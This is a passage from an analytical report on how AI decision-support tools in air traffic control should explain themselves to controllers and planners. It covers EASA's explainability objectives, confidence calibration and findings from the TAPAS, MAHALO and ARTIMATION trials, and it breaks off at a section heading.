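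Responsibility is less settled. In 2024, EASA considered accountability unchanged up to level 2 and expected level 3 to need special treatment. In its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA suggests asking applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

How soon any of this will matter is also unclear. SESAR JU plans for European air traffic management to reach level 2 on its own scale by 2035 and level 4, equivalent to EASA's 3A, for some phases of flight by 2045. In October 2024, EASA did not expect autonomous systems in commercial aviation until after 2050. The 2045 target is compatible with that forecast only if a system with a human safeguard doesn't count as autonomous. EASA tied its forecast to the AI technology of the time, so the forecast may already be out of date.

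### Does more automation always need more explanation?

A controller must understand more at each level from 1A to 2B, as the tool takes over first the analysis, then the action and then part of the decision. At 3A, the controller needs to understand only the limits of the system and the state of the traffic at a handover, and at 3B there is no operator to inform. A rule requiring more explanation at each level would give the most text to a 3A controller, who has the least use for it before an alert and the least time to read it afterwards.

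The level of automation only partly determines what developers and certifiers need explained, because their reasons for wanting explanations apply to a 1A warning as much as to a 3B system. EASA adjusts its demands to both the AI level and criticality, meaning how much harm a failure could do. It treats the two as largely independent and notes that even a 1A application can be safety-critical. For example, a learned warning that misses conflicts can contribute to a collision, so the certifier should ask for more explanation of it than of a 3B system that schedules cleaning vehicles at an airport, which probably can't contribute to one.

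The need for explanation also depends on how complex the system is. SESAR JU points out that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI. A system that automates such a task may act entirely on its own and still be easy for a certifier to understand, because its rules are ordinary code.

The claim is still partly true, because moving up the scale removes a human check. Suppose a 2A tool proposes a dangerous turn once in 10,000 conflicts and controllers catch nine out of ten. One dangerous turn in 100,000 conflicts then reaches an aircraft. If the tool moves to 3A and nothing else catches the errors, it must propose dangerous turns a tenth as often to be equally safe.

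Proving this also takes about ten times as much testing. If a tool makes no error in *n* independent and representative trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. The tester therefore needs about 30,000 conflicts without an error to show a rate below one in 10,000, and about 300,000 to show a rate below one in 100,000. A developer who could explain which kinds of traffic produce the dangerous turns could at least focus the search for errors on that traffic.

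## What must operators be shown while they work?

A controller using the conflict tool at EASA's level 2A must accept or refuse the right turn using only what the screen shows in the time available. EASA's 2024 concept paper sets ten objectives (EXP-10 to EXP-19) for "operational explainability", meaning what pilots, controllers, control-room supervisors and maintenance engineers can find out about a system's results while they use it. To make this measurable, EASA divided it into five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity.

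EASA sees a need for such explanations only from level 1B upwards. At level 1A the operator's job stays the same, so the agency considers existing rules for interface design sufficient, and cites one for flight decks. Controllers have no equivalent rule, and EASA concedes in the same concept paper that the EU regulation on air traffic management contains no human factors requirements for equipment design, only a duty to assess the safety of changes, including their effect on people. Yet one of EASA's examples of a 1A system is a conflict probe improved with AI. Warnings generated by machine learning could therefore reach controllers without any rule about what the display must explain, which looks like an oversight.

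### Clarity, relevance and detail

Under EXP-10, the developer determines how much explanation is needed for each output that matters to a task. For the conflict tool, these outputs are the warning, the proposed turn and any alert that the tool has reached its limits.

Under EXP-11, explanations should be clear and unambiguous. The instruction "right 10" on a screen, for example, could mean a right turn of 10 degrees or a right turn to heading 010. For a northbound aircraft the two are the same, but an eastbound aircraft would have to turn 280 degrees to reach heading 010. A developer who tested the display only on northbound traffic would miss the problem.

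EXP-12 is probably the most useful of the ten, because it gives a test that an explanation can fail. EASA counts an explanation as relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. It suggests six kinds of content:

- the goal of the action
- the assumptions and context behind the training
- how the system reached this result, including the weight of each factor
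- which features of the situation it took into account
- any trade-off it made, for example between cost and risk
- the sources of its data

Only some of these help a controller judge whether the right turn is safe. The goal is obvious, and the controller can learn little from the network's weights. The features and sources are more useful, because a controller who sees that the tool relied on an old flight plan has a reason to refuse the turn.

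EXP-13 covers the level of abstraction, EASA's term for the amount of detail. This level should depend on the task, the urgency, the operator's expertise and the operator's trust in the system. EASA expects people who trust a system to accept less detail and people who don't to ask for more. This expectation is plausible, but using it as a design rule is risky because operators who trust the system too much would get the least information for noticing its errors. EASA warns in its 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities that operators may trust a system's output too much or too little.

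EXP-14 allows developers to let operators adjust the level of detail, but doesn't require it. The designer can also choose a default level, or have the system adapt the detail to the situation within set limits. When one controller hands a working position to another in a control room, the first controller's settings could hide something the second expects to see.

### Timing, validity and limits

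Under EXP-15, the developer defines when each explanation becomes available. Some explanations come before the shift. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what operators learn in training and later use to work out for themselves why the system did something. During operations, EASA wants operators to receive information before any action that affects how the operation proceeds. For example, lowering an aircraft's undercarriage changes how the aircraft performs, so the crew should know before the system does it. EASA also wants short-term, tactical information to come before the action. But in a time-critical situation, it sees no need for a real-time explanation and no benefit from one.

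Resolving a conflict two minutes away is both tactical and time-critical, so the guidance supports two opposing answers. The sensible approach is to show the controller the facts needed to check the turn before they give the instruction, and to leave the reasons for preferring it to another turn until later. Under EXP-16, the operator can request an explanation, or more detail, when needed.

Another objective, HF-04, concerns decisions that the operator has to cross-check. EASA expects the design to leave the operator enough time to intervene, given the amount of information on display and how critical the action is. A developer who adds a line of text should therefore check that the controller still has time to read it. EASA also suggests presenting information through whichever sense is free, which is sight for a controller listening to pilots on the radio.

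Under EXP-17, the developer should ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests ways of meeting the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but none for this one. The objective also doesn't specify whether a valid explanation must describe the traffic correctly or accurately reflect what the network computed.

In the example, turning the eastbound aircraft right by 10 degrees would leave the same 10.5 miles as turning the northbound one. So a message that the tool chose the northbound aircraft because this gives the most room would be false, even if it sounded reasonable. The statement that a left turn would leave only 4.8 miles is true, and a conventional program can check it. Until there is an accepted way to show that an explanation matches the network's computation, an operator's screen should probably show only statements that can be checked this way.

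The last two objectives cover the system's limits and unsafe conditions. Under EXP-18, operators should have training and instructions on what to do when monitoring shows that conditions are outside the operational design domain or that confidence in an output is too low. Under EXP-19, they should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, warns in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a system at the edge of its domain may stop giving answers or invent them without alerting the user. None of the ten objectives requires a confidence figure on the screen.

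### What the newer proposals change

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposed Issue 03 keeps operational explainability separate from the explainability that developers and certifiers need. The wording of Issue 03 isn't final, since EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August.

In November 2025, EASA proposed a set of specifications, NPA 2025-07, that would turn this guidance into rules. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, the specification on human-centred design (DS.AI.170) covers operational explainability, along with shared situation awareness, task allocation and error handling.

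EASA has also changed its stated purpose for explainability. In 2024 it worried mainly that operators would lose sight of the logic behind automatic decisions, which could reduce their trust and make them work less efficiently with the system. It now tells Halldale that explainability helps ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can safely intervene. This aim is better because an assessor can test whether operators know the limits and intervene when they should. Consistent with this change, Waller's slides for EASA move over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors, where display designers have to address it.

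### Choosing content with the agent transparency model

EASA's objectives leave developers a lot of freedom over what to display. The situation-awareness-based agent transparency model helps them choose. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed it for soldiers working with robots and other software agents, and published it in 2014.

The model builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness. In her account, people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. Chen and colleagues applied these steps to what a person needs to know about a machine. The operator should be able to see what the machine is doing and trying to achieve, why it is doing it, and what it expects to happen, with the uncertainty of that prediction. (They number these as levels 1 to 3, which have nothing to do with levels of automation.)

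Judged against the model, the six kinds of content that EASA suggests under EXP-12 lack the expected result, even though the figure a controller needs most is the separation after the turn. EASA asks for expected consequences in its objectives for human-AI teaming, but those objectives apply mainly to level 2B.

The model doesn't specify how much to show or when, which EASA's objectives on detail and timing at least address. Its "why" also needs care with a neural network, because a designer who has to fill that part of the screen may supply a reason that is merely plausible. Whether operators make better decisions with such displays has to be tested in experiments.

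### Twelve seconds to read

Suppose a late change of course puts the two aircraft on the same crossing tracks as before, and the tool first warns the controller two minutes before they are closest. The 10-degree turn no longer works, because even if it took effect at once, it would leave only 4.8 miles between them.

A right turn of 20 degrees still works. If it takes effect T minutes before the closest approach, the separation is about 2.79 + 1.96T miles. This is 6.7 miles with two minutes left and drops to 5 miles with about 1.13 minutes, or 68 seconds, left. The aircraft must therefore turn within 52 seconds of the warning.

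The controller can't spend all of that time reading. The first figure in this table comes from the geometry, and the deductions are rough assumptions.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Time until the 20-degree turn stops working | 52 |
| Controller speaks the instruction | −5 |
| Pilot reads it back and sets the new heading | −10 |
| Delay because the aircraft turns gradually | −10 |
| Controller notices the alert and finds the two aircraft | −5 |
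| Controller checks the new path for other traffic and weather | −10 |
| Left for reading | 12 |

At a normal silent reading speed of four words a second, an operator can read 48 words in 12 seconds. Numbers take longer to read, and a call from another pilot could take up all 12 seconds.

The tool's update rate matters even more. The TAPAS prototype receives new tracks every 30 seconds, so if the change of course came just after an update, the warning could appear half a minute late. The controller would then miss the deadline even without reading anything, so more frequent updates would help more than any explanation.

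A screen for this case could look as follows, where A is the northbound aircraft and B is the eastbound one. The example assumes the tool has no weather data.

| Operator's question | Shown at once | Shown on request | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the tool proposing? | "Turn A right 20 degrees", with both aircraft marked on the radar picture | Age of the radar tracks and flight plans | Model version, which belongs in the log |
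| Why? | "A and B: 2.8 miles in 2:00" | "Same turn left: 0.3 miles. B right 20 degrees: 5.9 miles" | How strongly each input influenced the network |
| What will happen? | "5.9 miles. Say within 27 seconds", with A's new path drawn on the radar picture | Closest other aircraft after the turn | Effects on traffic much later |
| How sure is this? | "Weather not checked" | Separation if A turns late | Any confidence figure that nobody has calibrated |

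The text shown at once is about 20 words long and takes about five seconds to read. It gives 5.9 miles instead of 6.7 because the instruction needs about 25 seconds to take effect. The 6.7 figure would be correct only if the aircraft turned the moment the warning appeared. The time limit of 27 seconds is the 52 seconds minus the same 25.

Although the comparison with a left turn is the most dramatic number in the table, the controller sees it only on request, because a controller who follows the proposal doesn't need it. But a controller who is thinking of turning A left instead needs it badly, which could justify a conventional check that warns of a dangerous instruction before the controller gives it.

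In the original example, the first warning comes 7 minutes and 45 seconds ahead. Similar deductions leave nearly five minutes for the 10-degree turn, so the controller has time to read everything available on request and compare other solutions. The short message should stay in the same place in both cases so that a controller in a hurry doesn't have to search for it.

### Completeness costs attention

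According to EASA, a long explanation takes mental effort to process and loses its value if the operator can't absorb it, while a very short one may leave the operator understanding too little. If the screen devoted one 15-word sentence to each of EASA's six kinds of content, the controller would need over 22 seconds to read the 90 words. That is almost twice the time available, and each aircraft would fly about 3 miles in the meantime.

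Even when there is plenty of time, a controller who is reading about one pair of aircraft isn't watching the others. People also learn to skip a message that is nearly always the same. "Weather not checked" would have this problem because it would appear with every proposal. It would be better to teach the limitation in training and show the line only when the radar picture has a storm near the new path. This would work only if the display receives weather data that the tool doesn't use.

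Leaving out information can be just as harmful if it would have changed the operator's decision. The age of the flight plan matters only when the plan is old, so the screen could show the age immediately in that case and otherwise only on request.

### When a confidence figure helps

Chen and colleagues' model includes uncertainty, and a percentage next to the proposal seems an easy way to show it. The percentage is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so about 90 in 100 proposals marked 90 per cent should turn out to be good.

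Suppose the tool makes 1,000 proposals, 800 with a stated confidence of 99 per cent and 200 with 70 per cent. Controllers accept the high-confidence proposals after a glance, but check the other 200 thoroughly and catch every bad one among them.

| Figure shown | Proposals | Bad ones if calibrated | Bad ones if the 99 should be 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 800 | 8 | 80 |
| 70 per cent | 200 | 60 | 60 |

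With calibrated figures, 8 bad proposals get past the controllers. If the tool is right only 90 per cent of the time when it shows 99 per cent, 80 do, and the screen looks the same in both cases. A badly calibrated figure can be worse than none, because without a figure the controllers would have had less reason to relax about those 800 proposals.

A useful confidence figure has to be calibrated and also has to differ between good proposals and bad ones. The calibrated tool is right in 932 cases out of 1,000, so it could show 93 per cent beside every proposal and be almost perfectly calibrated, but that would not help controllers choose which proposals to check.

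A network trained by reinforcement learning typically outputs an action's expected reward or a preference score, not the probability that a turn will keep the aircraft apart. Developers have to compute that probability separately and keep monitoring it in service. A figure calibrated on Spanish en-route traffic may be wrong elsewhere, so the display should remove it when the aircraft or traffic falls outside the operational design domain.

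Two pilots' organisations, in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), ask for "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches a system's actual reliability. For the conflict tool, a range in miles would probably support this better than a percentage. If the screen showed "5.9 miles, at worst 5.1", the controller could compare the lower figure with the required 5 and order a sharper turn if the margin seemed too small. The range must also be calibrated, which developers can check by counting how often the actual separation in recorded flights fell below the lower figure.

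## What did air traffic controllers want when this was tested?

TAPAS, the project behind the conflict prototype, tested two displays with working air traffic controllers. It ran from 2020 to 2022 under CRIDA, the research centre of the Spanish air navigation provider ENAIRE. The project based its transparency principles on trials at SESAR levels 1 to 3, which range from decision support to automation that acts under supervision. According to CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software*, the results could influence regulation because EASA has expressed interest in using them in its AI guidance.

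The project chose two tasks that differ in urgency and danger. A flow planner works on the next day's traffic, and mistakes usually cause delays, whereas a controller has minutes to act and a mistake can kill people.

### Planning tomorrow's traffic

Each sector of airspace has a declared capacity, the number of flights that may enter it in an hour. The TAPAS planning tool labels a sector a "hotspot" when demand exceeds 110 per cent of capacity, so a sector with a capacity of 40 becomes a hotspot with the 45th flight. Planners remove hotspots by holding flights on the ground or keeping them low enough to avoid a busy sector.

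Choosing which flights to delay is hard because a flight that leaves half an hour late may add to a hotspot somewhere else. *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings* (Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that plans for the whole of Spain at once, with more than 6,500 flights on a July day. It simulates the day in 10-minute steps. At each step, a neural network adds between 0 and 10 minutes of delay to every flight still on the ground.

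The network is a deep Q-network. For each option it estimates a Q-value, the total future reward that should follow from choosing that option, with later rewards counting for less. The tool then picks the option with the highest value. When the tool uses delays, the reward for each flight is:

- C − D/D_max, if the flight is in no hotspot
- −c × H/L, if it is in at least one

Here D is the flight's delay so far, D_max is the most delay it may receive, H is the time it spends in hotspots, L is the length of the longest flight that day, and C and c are positive constants. The best result for a flight is therefore to avoid every hotspot with as little delay as possible.

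On traffic from 14 July 2019, the tool cut the number of hotspots from 92 to about 5, with an average delay of 10.7 minutes per flight. The measures planners actually imposed that day left 74 hotspots, but the average delay was only 2.7 minutes.

To explain the network's choices, the team trained decision trees to imitate it, one for each possible delay. The trees usually, but not always, choose the same delay as the network. The software follows the path through the tree for the chosen delay and lists the conditions on that path as arguments. A path through the tree for a different delay supplies the counterarguments. In one example, the arguments for giving a flight one more minute of delay included that it was in three hotspots, already had one minute of delay and would spend 19 minutes in its first sector. The counterarguments concerned which sectors the hotspots were in.

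All of that explains a single minute of delay. Another flight, IBE3340, was delayed by a total of 100 minutes in 23 separate changes. The published examples list five to eight conditions each, so a full explanation of that flight's delay would contain between 115 and 184 conditions. Planners could look up these conditions on a second screen, which also charted the demand in each sector and let them compare solutions.

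### Resolving conflicts without an explanation module

The network that proposed the right turn uses a different kind of reinforcement learning. *Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts* (Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) represents the traffic as a graph, in which each aircraft is a point and a line joins any two aircraft in conflict. Each line carries data about the pair, such as the time to their closest approach and the angle at which their tracks cross. The network combines each aircraft's data with its neighbours' so that it can learn instructions that work together. It chooses among 32 options, most of which pair an instruction with a duration of 30 seconds to 3 minutes.

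The prototype's display showed the facts about the conflict, any earlier conflict and instruction that had led to it, and a list of possible instructions ranked by how likely they were to work. Valle and colleagues left out explanations of the network's choices because they considered the conflicts and solutions self-explanatory and because controllers would have little time to read.

### Two trials of three days each

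Operational staff from ENAIRE took part in both trials, and according to CORDIS, trainers and industry representatives also tested the simulations. The researchers watched over the participants' shoulders, gave them questionnaires and debriefed them. In the planning trial, the questionnaires covered situation awareness, workload and automation.

The planners went first, working through eight exercises based on busy summer days in 2019. They did some by hand, some with the tool proposing solutions and some with the tool acting alone. The manual exercises were harder than the real job because planners had to calculate delays that a program normally calculates for them. Comparisons with the manual exercises therefore make the new tool look better than it would against the planners' normal work.

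Several months later, controllers handled recorded traffic in two high-altitude sectors of the Madrid control centre while someone played the pilots. They worked without the second controller who would normally support them. The team had trained the network on Barcelona's sectors rather than Madrid's, and Valle and colleagues don't discuss what effect this had.

### Planners used the detail in training and then mostly left it

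The planners found the explanations appropriate, though sometimes hard to access. They explored the explanations with interest while learning the tool, but consulted them much less once they were running realistic scenarios. They said the step-by-step account of the algorithm would be more useful for training and certification.

Planners did go back to the detailed screens when a solution was very complicated. For example, the tool might delay a flight that had not been in any hotspot, because delays to other flights had created a new hotspot. So planners most wanted reasons when they couldn't guess them, and those reasons are also the hardest to follow. The decision trees are poorly suited to such cases because they list the conditions for one flight at one step and don't show how one delay led to another.

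This may be why the planners asked for traceability. They wanted to start with a summary for each sector, such as how many flights a solution affected and how much delay it saved, and then trace it to individual flights. The tool presented its solutions by flight, whereas planners think in sectors.

They also wanted to be able to accept part of a solution. Kravaris and colleagues report that planners could select some of the measures, but that the remaining plan didn't always work because the measures depended on one another. According to Valle and colleagues, planners had to accept all of the measures or none. Either way, a planner responsible for Madrid was asked to approve a plan for all of Spain. Approval means less when the only alternative is to reject the whole plan.

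Some planners insisted that the tool must not favour any airline or country. Checking this requires information about the model as a whole, not just a list of conditions for one flight. A description of the network's inputs partly helps, because they include a flight's delay, sectors, hotspots and take-off time but not its airline. The network could still disadvantage an airline that flies mostly through busy sectors, so a developer would also have to compare delays across airlines.

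### The opaque program that planners already trust

The planners considered level 3 feasible and saw no need for many explanations at that level. They wanted the tool to be effective and expected to develop trust by using it. Valle and colleagues link this attitude to CASA (Computer Assisted Slot Allocation), the EUROCONTROL program that already assigns delays automatically. CASA is a black box to planners, but they trust it because it solves the imbalances.

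The comparison is good evidence that people can work with a program that gives no reason for each output, but weaker evidence that they trust it because it performs well. Kravaris and colleagues counted 100 hotspots in Spanish airspace on 5 July 2019 before the day's delays and 99 afterwards. Planners leave many hotspots for colleagues to resolve on the day, so their trust in CASA may come as much from habit, and from knowing that someone else will deal with the rest, as from its results.

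CASA is also much less opaque than a neural network. According to Kravaris and colleagues, it delays flights entering a congested area on a first-come, first-regulated basis. A planner who knows that rule has a global explanation of the program, even without a local explanation of any particular delay. There is no equally short and accurate description of how the deep Q-network assigns delays. The CASA example therefore doesn't show that planners would trust a learned system they knew nothing about.

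### Controllers asked for five facts

The controllers understood the conflict display quickly and said that they needed little or no extra training. Given the choice, they would have kept only a few items:

- which aircraft are in conflict
- how long until the conflict
- how close the aircraft will come
- the best solution
- when or where the aircraft should return to its flight plan

The last item is separate from the conflict. A controller who turns an aircraft has to remember to turn it back, and the controllers considered a solution incomplete without that step. They preferred to see one solution by default and others on request, instead of the ranked list. A three-dimensional map of the conflict added nothing for them because the radar screen already showed the traffic. They found the tool very useful once the team moved it from a separate screen to the radar display, where they didn't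 have to look away from the aircraft.

Most of the controllers said that more information would not necessarily have improved their understanding. Conflicts often left them little time, and they filled the gaps from their own experience. This supports keeping the screen sparse, as reading times alone would suggest. However, the controllers had never seen an explanation of the network's choices, so they were judging whether they needed one without having tried it.

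They did have complaints about the proposals. They said the tool should respect each aircraft's maximum altitude and, if a flight is due to descend anyway, use that descent to solve the conflict. Vouros and colleagues note in a footnote that their method ignores differences in what aircraft can do. That footnote would have been more useful to a controller than reasons for any single proposal, because it identifies a class of proposals to check. The planners ran into a similar limit. In long, heavy overloads, today's planners would change the layout of the sectors, but the planning tool could not do this and produced very high delays.

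Controllers tended to accept a solution they would not have chosen themselves, provided it resolved the conflict. This could be good judgement, since there are often several safe answers, or it could be the beginning of over-reliance. To tell which, Valle and colleagues would have had to include proposals that looked reasonable but were wrong and count how many the controllers accepted, and they report no such test.

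### Controllers disagreed about level 3

The controllers considered levels 1 and 2 workable but were divided over level 3. Many of their objections had little to do with explanations. They expected that a controller who only monitors would gradually lose the skill to take over, much as Bainbridge had argued about operators in general. If level 3 were introduced, they wanted the system to report its malfunctions and switch to a degraded mode, and they wanted enough training to regain control. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes one line of later work, which would vary the amount of automation with demand to keep controllers engaged.

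Valle and colleagues tested takeovers by making the prototype malfunction at level 3. In every run the controller noticed, took over and solved the remaining conflicts. The team had expected this from such well-trained people and draws no strong conclusion from it. They don't give the number of runs or describe the malfunctions. Even ten independent runs without a miss would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with controllers missing about one malfunction in four. The type of fault also matters, because a tool that stops working is easier to notice than one that issues a plausible but dangerous turn.

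The test also could not address the controllers' main worry, that they would lose skill over years, because after three days they were as skilled as when they arrived.

### The principles

CORDIS describes the project deliverable *Principles for Transparency in AI/ML automation in ATM* as the final set of requirements for meeting the transparency criteria, based on the trials combined with analysis and expertise. Valle and colleagues' published conclusions amount to seven principles. The right-hand column gives the observations that each one seems to be based on.

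| Principle | Basis in the trials |
|---|---|
| Operators need to trust a system more than they need explanations, and trust grows with use | Planners' trust in CASA; controllers' wish for accurate solutions |
| Show the effect of a solution before the operator decides | Planners' requests for figures on delays and affected flights |
| Propose reliable and complete solutions, because one bad failure can destroy trust | Controllers' wish to know when a flight resumes its plan |
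| Match the detail to the time available, with most of it in training | Planners' falling use of the detailed screens |
| Let operators trace a solution down to its elements | Planners' difficulty with plans covering all of Spain |
| Don't expect operators to understand very complex solutions in real time | Planners' experience with measures that depended on one another |
| Do more research before using level 3 for conflicts | Controllers' fear of losing their skills |

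The second principle is probably the most useful to a designer, because an operator can act on the predicted effect of a solution and someone can later check whether the prediction was right. The third principle's claim about trust has the least support. Two three-day trials could hardly show how trust collapses after a serious failure or how long it takes to recover, so the claim must rest mostly on the participants' and researchers' general experience.

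Explanations still matter under the first principle. In his slides, *Explainability and Trust*, project coordinator Cordero writes that trust matters more to the operator than explanations, but that it has to be built beforehand through explanations, mainly during certification and training. He also wants developers to consider explainability from the design phase. After the planning trial, SESAR JU had announced that explainability was a key element in developing trust. That is compatible with Cordero's view if operators get their explanations before they start work.

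In the trials, the controllers got less explanation than the planners and called it sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in SESAR JU's *TAPAS*, a summary of the results, that controllers need a deeper understanding of an AI tool's solutions than operators whose work isn't safety-critical. The summary may mean that misunderstanding has worse consequences for a controller, which is true, but the controllers didn't ask for more explanation as a result.

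### How far the evidence goes

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* presents the principles as a framework for other applications, whatever their use case. Two small trials are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Kravaris and colleagues write that the number of operators limited them to a qualitative analysis, and Valle and colleagues don't say how many people took part.

Most of the findings are also opinions. The observation that planners consulted the detailed screens less during realistic work is stronger evidence, because it concerns what they did. But people can be wrong about which information helps them, and the published accounts include no measurements of how often or how quickly participants made good decisions. The abstract of *Deep reinforcement learning in service of air traffic controllers* (Papadopoulos, Bastas and colleagues, 2024) says that controllers validated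 the conflict tool's handling of transparency in simulation, which is fair if "validated" means that they found the information sufficient. Valle and colleagues call for further research with more extensive measures of human performance.

The experienced controllers in the trial said they could manage without more information because of their expertise, but the same group feared that level 3 would erode that expertise. If they were right on both points, a display that suited them in the trial might not suit them after ten years of monitoring. It might not suit a newly trained controller either.

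Above all, neither trial had a control condition, in which people do the same task without the explanations. Comparing the two trials can't replace a control, because the planners and the controllers had different jobs, tools and amounts of time. The planning trial could easily have included one. The researchers could have given all the planners the same traffic with a few bad solutions mixed in, switched off the decision trees for half of them, and counted how many bad solutions each half approved.

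## Does more transparency improve operators' decisions?

The TAPAS trials couldn't show whether explanations improved operators' decisions because nobody did the same task without them. MAHALO, another SESAR project on air traffic conflicts, made that comparison. Its results give little support to the idea that more transparency leads to better decisions. They also expose a weakness in how researchers usually test this idea, which is by measuring how readily people agree with the machine.

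### Nine kinds of advice for 34 controllers

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues gave 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden advice that varied in how closely it matched the controller's own style and in how much the screen explained.

The plainest display showed the proposed heading as a line. A fuller one added a diagram that marked in red the headings leading to a conflict, and the fullest also included text about the solution, such as the intended distance between the two aircraft. Some of the advice was modelled on the individual controller's own habits and some on the group's. The "optimised" advice came from a reinforcement learning program designed to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible, regardless of controllers' habits. Each controller saw all nine combinations of display and advice in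 two different conflicts, for a total of 18 runs.

A few weeks earlier, the team had the controllers solve 36 conflicts by hand to learn their styles. This was too little data to train a model on one person, so the team based the personal advice on patterns in each controller's six solutions to the same conflict. Only a few controllers were very consistent. Most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how much room they left.

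After the team discarded faulty data from two people, the sample was 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Transparency had no significant overall effect on acceptance, understanding, workload, response time or anything else the team measured. If anything, controllers reacted slightly worse to advice that came with more information. Similarity, by contrast, significantly changed how far controllers agreed with the advice in three of the four conflicts. The published statistics imply that it accounted for 34 to 61 per cent of the variation in agreement in those conflicts, after setting aside general differences between controllers (a measure called partial eta squared).

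The null result makes a large effect of transparency unlikely, but with so few participants, the team could easily have missed a moderate one. When 18 people each try two displays, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. With 14 people, the difference has to be about 0.8. The more transparent displays also had little left to explain, because the conflicts involved only two aircraft and, in Sweden, the middle half of the ratings for understanding the personal advice lay between 5 and 6 out of 6 even with the plainest display.

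The team concludes that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but controllers clearly agreed more with personal advice than with optimised advice in only one of the four conflicts. In another, the Italian controllers agreed more with the optimised advice and, with the plainest display, rated it as closer to their own solution than the advice modelled on them. A safer reading is that controllers liked advice resembling what they would have done, whichever program produced it.

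### Why a clearer display can lower acceptance

The team split the controllers at each site into two halves, according to how close the distance they usually leave between aircraft was to the distance the optimised advice aimed for. As the display became more transparent, controllers in the closer half reacted about the same or better, while the others tended to react worse. With the fullest display in one Italian conflict, the typical controller in the closer half left the proposed distance unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by about 2.6 miles.

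Transparency can reduce acceptance of a system's advice without making anyone less safe. The right turn of 10 degrees, for example, leaves 10.5 miles between the two aircraft. A controller who normally leaves about 7 might accept the turn if the screen shows only a line, because the line looks reasonable. If the screen also gives the distance, the same controller can see that the turn is wider than necessary and cut it to 5 degrees, which leaves 6.7 miles and makes the route slightly shorter.

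Westin and colleagues prefer to judge transparency by whether operators understand enough to decide if the advice suits the situation. In their view, transparency should increase acceptance of good advice and decrease acceptance of bad advice. If an experiment measures success by acceptance, a well-informed refusal therefore counts as a failure. They consider even the aim of matching acceptance to the quality of the advice misleading, because what is optimal depends partly on the controller's preferences.

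The argument about bad advice is right and applies well beyond air traffic control. The objection about preferences holds only when the choice is among safe solutions. Whether a turn should leave 7 or 10 miles between aircraft is largely a matter of preference, but a turn that leaves 4.8 miles is unsafe whatever the controller prefers.

MAHALO didn't test the argument on advice that was wrong in this sense. The optimised advice aimed for distances between 6.6 and 10.7 miles, all above the 5-mile minimum, so controllers who changed it were expressing a preference rather than catching an error. The Italian controllers couldn't reject advice outright and could only change the instruction for the aircraft the tool had chosen.

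The result for the two halves is also less firm than the argument. Each half had only seven or nine people. The team compared them on seven measures, in four conflicts and with three displays, which makes 84 comparisons. About four would be significant by chance, and 11 were. Four of the 11 appeared with the plainest display, so the halves already differed when the screen showed no explanation. The team didn't directly test whether the difference grew with transparency.

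### "As long as the system is doing the right thing"

Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) turned MAHALO's results into design guidelines in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. They recommend explanations mainly when the system's solution differs from the operator's or the operator doesn't understand it. In a disagreement, the system should be able to show why its solution is better. They also conclude that highly personalised advice with little transparency is the most beneficial combination, since nobody needs an explanation as long as the system is doing the right thing.

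A system's similarity to a controller's own style doesn't show the controller whether the system is doing the right thing. If a controller tends to overlook descending traffic, a model trained on that controller's solutions may overlook it too. The controller, who is the only person in a position to stop the error, will then see advice that looks right.

The guideline to give explanations when the controller and the tool disagree has the same gap. If both make the same mistake, the guideline doesn't call for an explanation. It is still sensible, because explanations are most likely to change a decision when the two disagree.

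### Experts preferred the "black box"

ARTIMATION, a SESAR project that ran at about the same time, compared three ways of presenting a solution. Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested them on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training (*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*). The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which is a search method rather than a model trained on data. It generates many sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best, then alters and recombines them.

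- The black box showed the proposed paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where the aircraft could fly safely and red areas where they would conflict.
- The storyboard went through the solution step by step, with an alternative and a version showing what to do if the controller waited.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of the displays for up to a minute, and then drew the solution they wanted to use. Afterwards they rated their understanding from 1 to 5. In easy conflicts, their average rating for understanding why the algorithm had produced its solution was 4.3 with the black box and the heat map, and 4.2 with the storyboard. In hard conflicts, it was 3.4 with all three. The extra information was meant to explain the algorithm's reasons, but it did not improve participants' understanding of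 them. It also made the solution harder to follow, and participants liked the tool less.

All 11 experts preferred the black box, mostly because it was simple and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also chose it. The name is somewhat misleading, because the display included the instructions and the resulting distance, which is much of what the TAPAS controllers asked for. The trial therefore compared a sensible short display with two longer ones, and doesn't show that controllers can do without information.

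The two groups also used the advice differently. Experts compared it with their own solution, which they assumed was better. Students gave both equal weight, trusted the advice more, and more often began to doubt their own solution when the two differed. It is unclear whether this helped the students. The drawings could have shown how often each display led to a good decision, but the published results include only ratings, interviews and measurements of brain activity.

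### More correct answers, and more confidence in wrong ones

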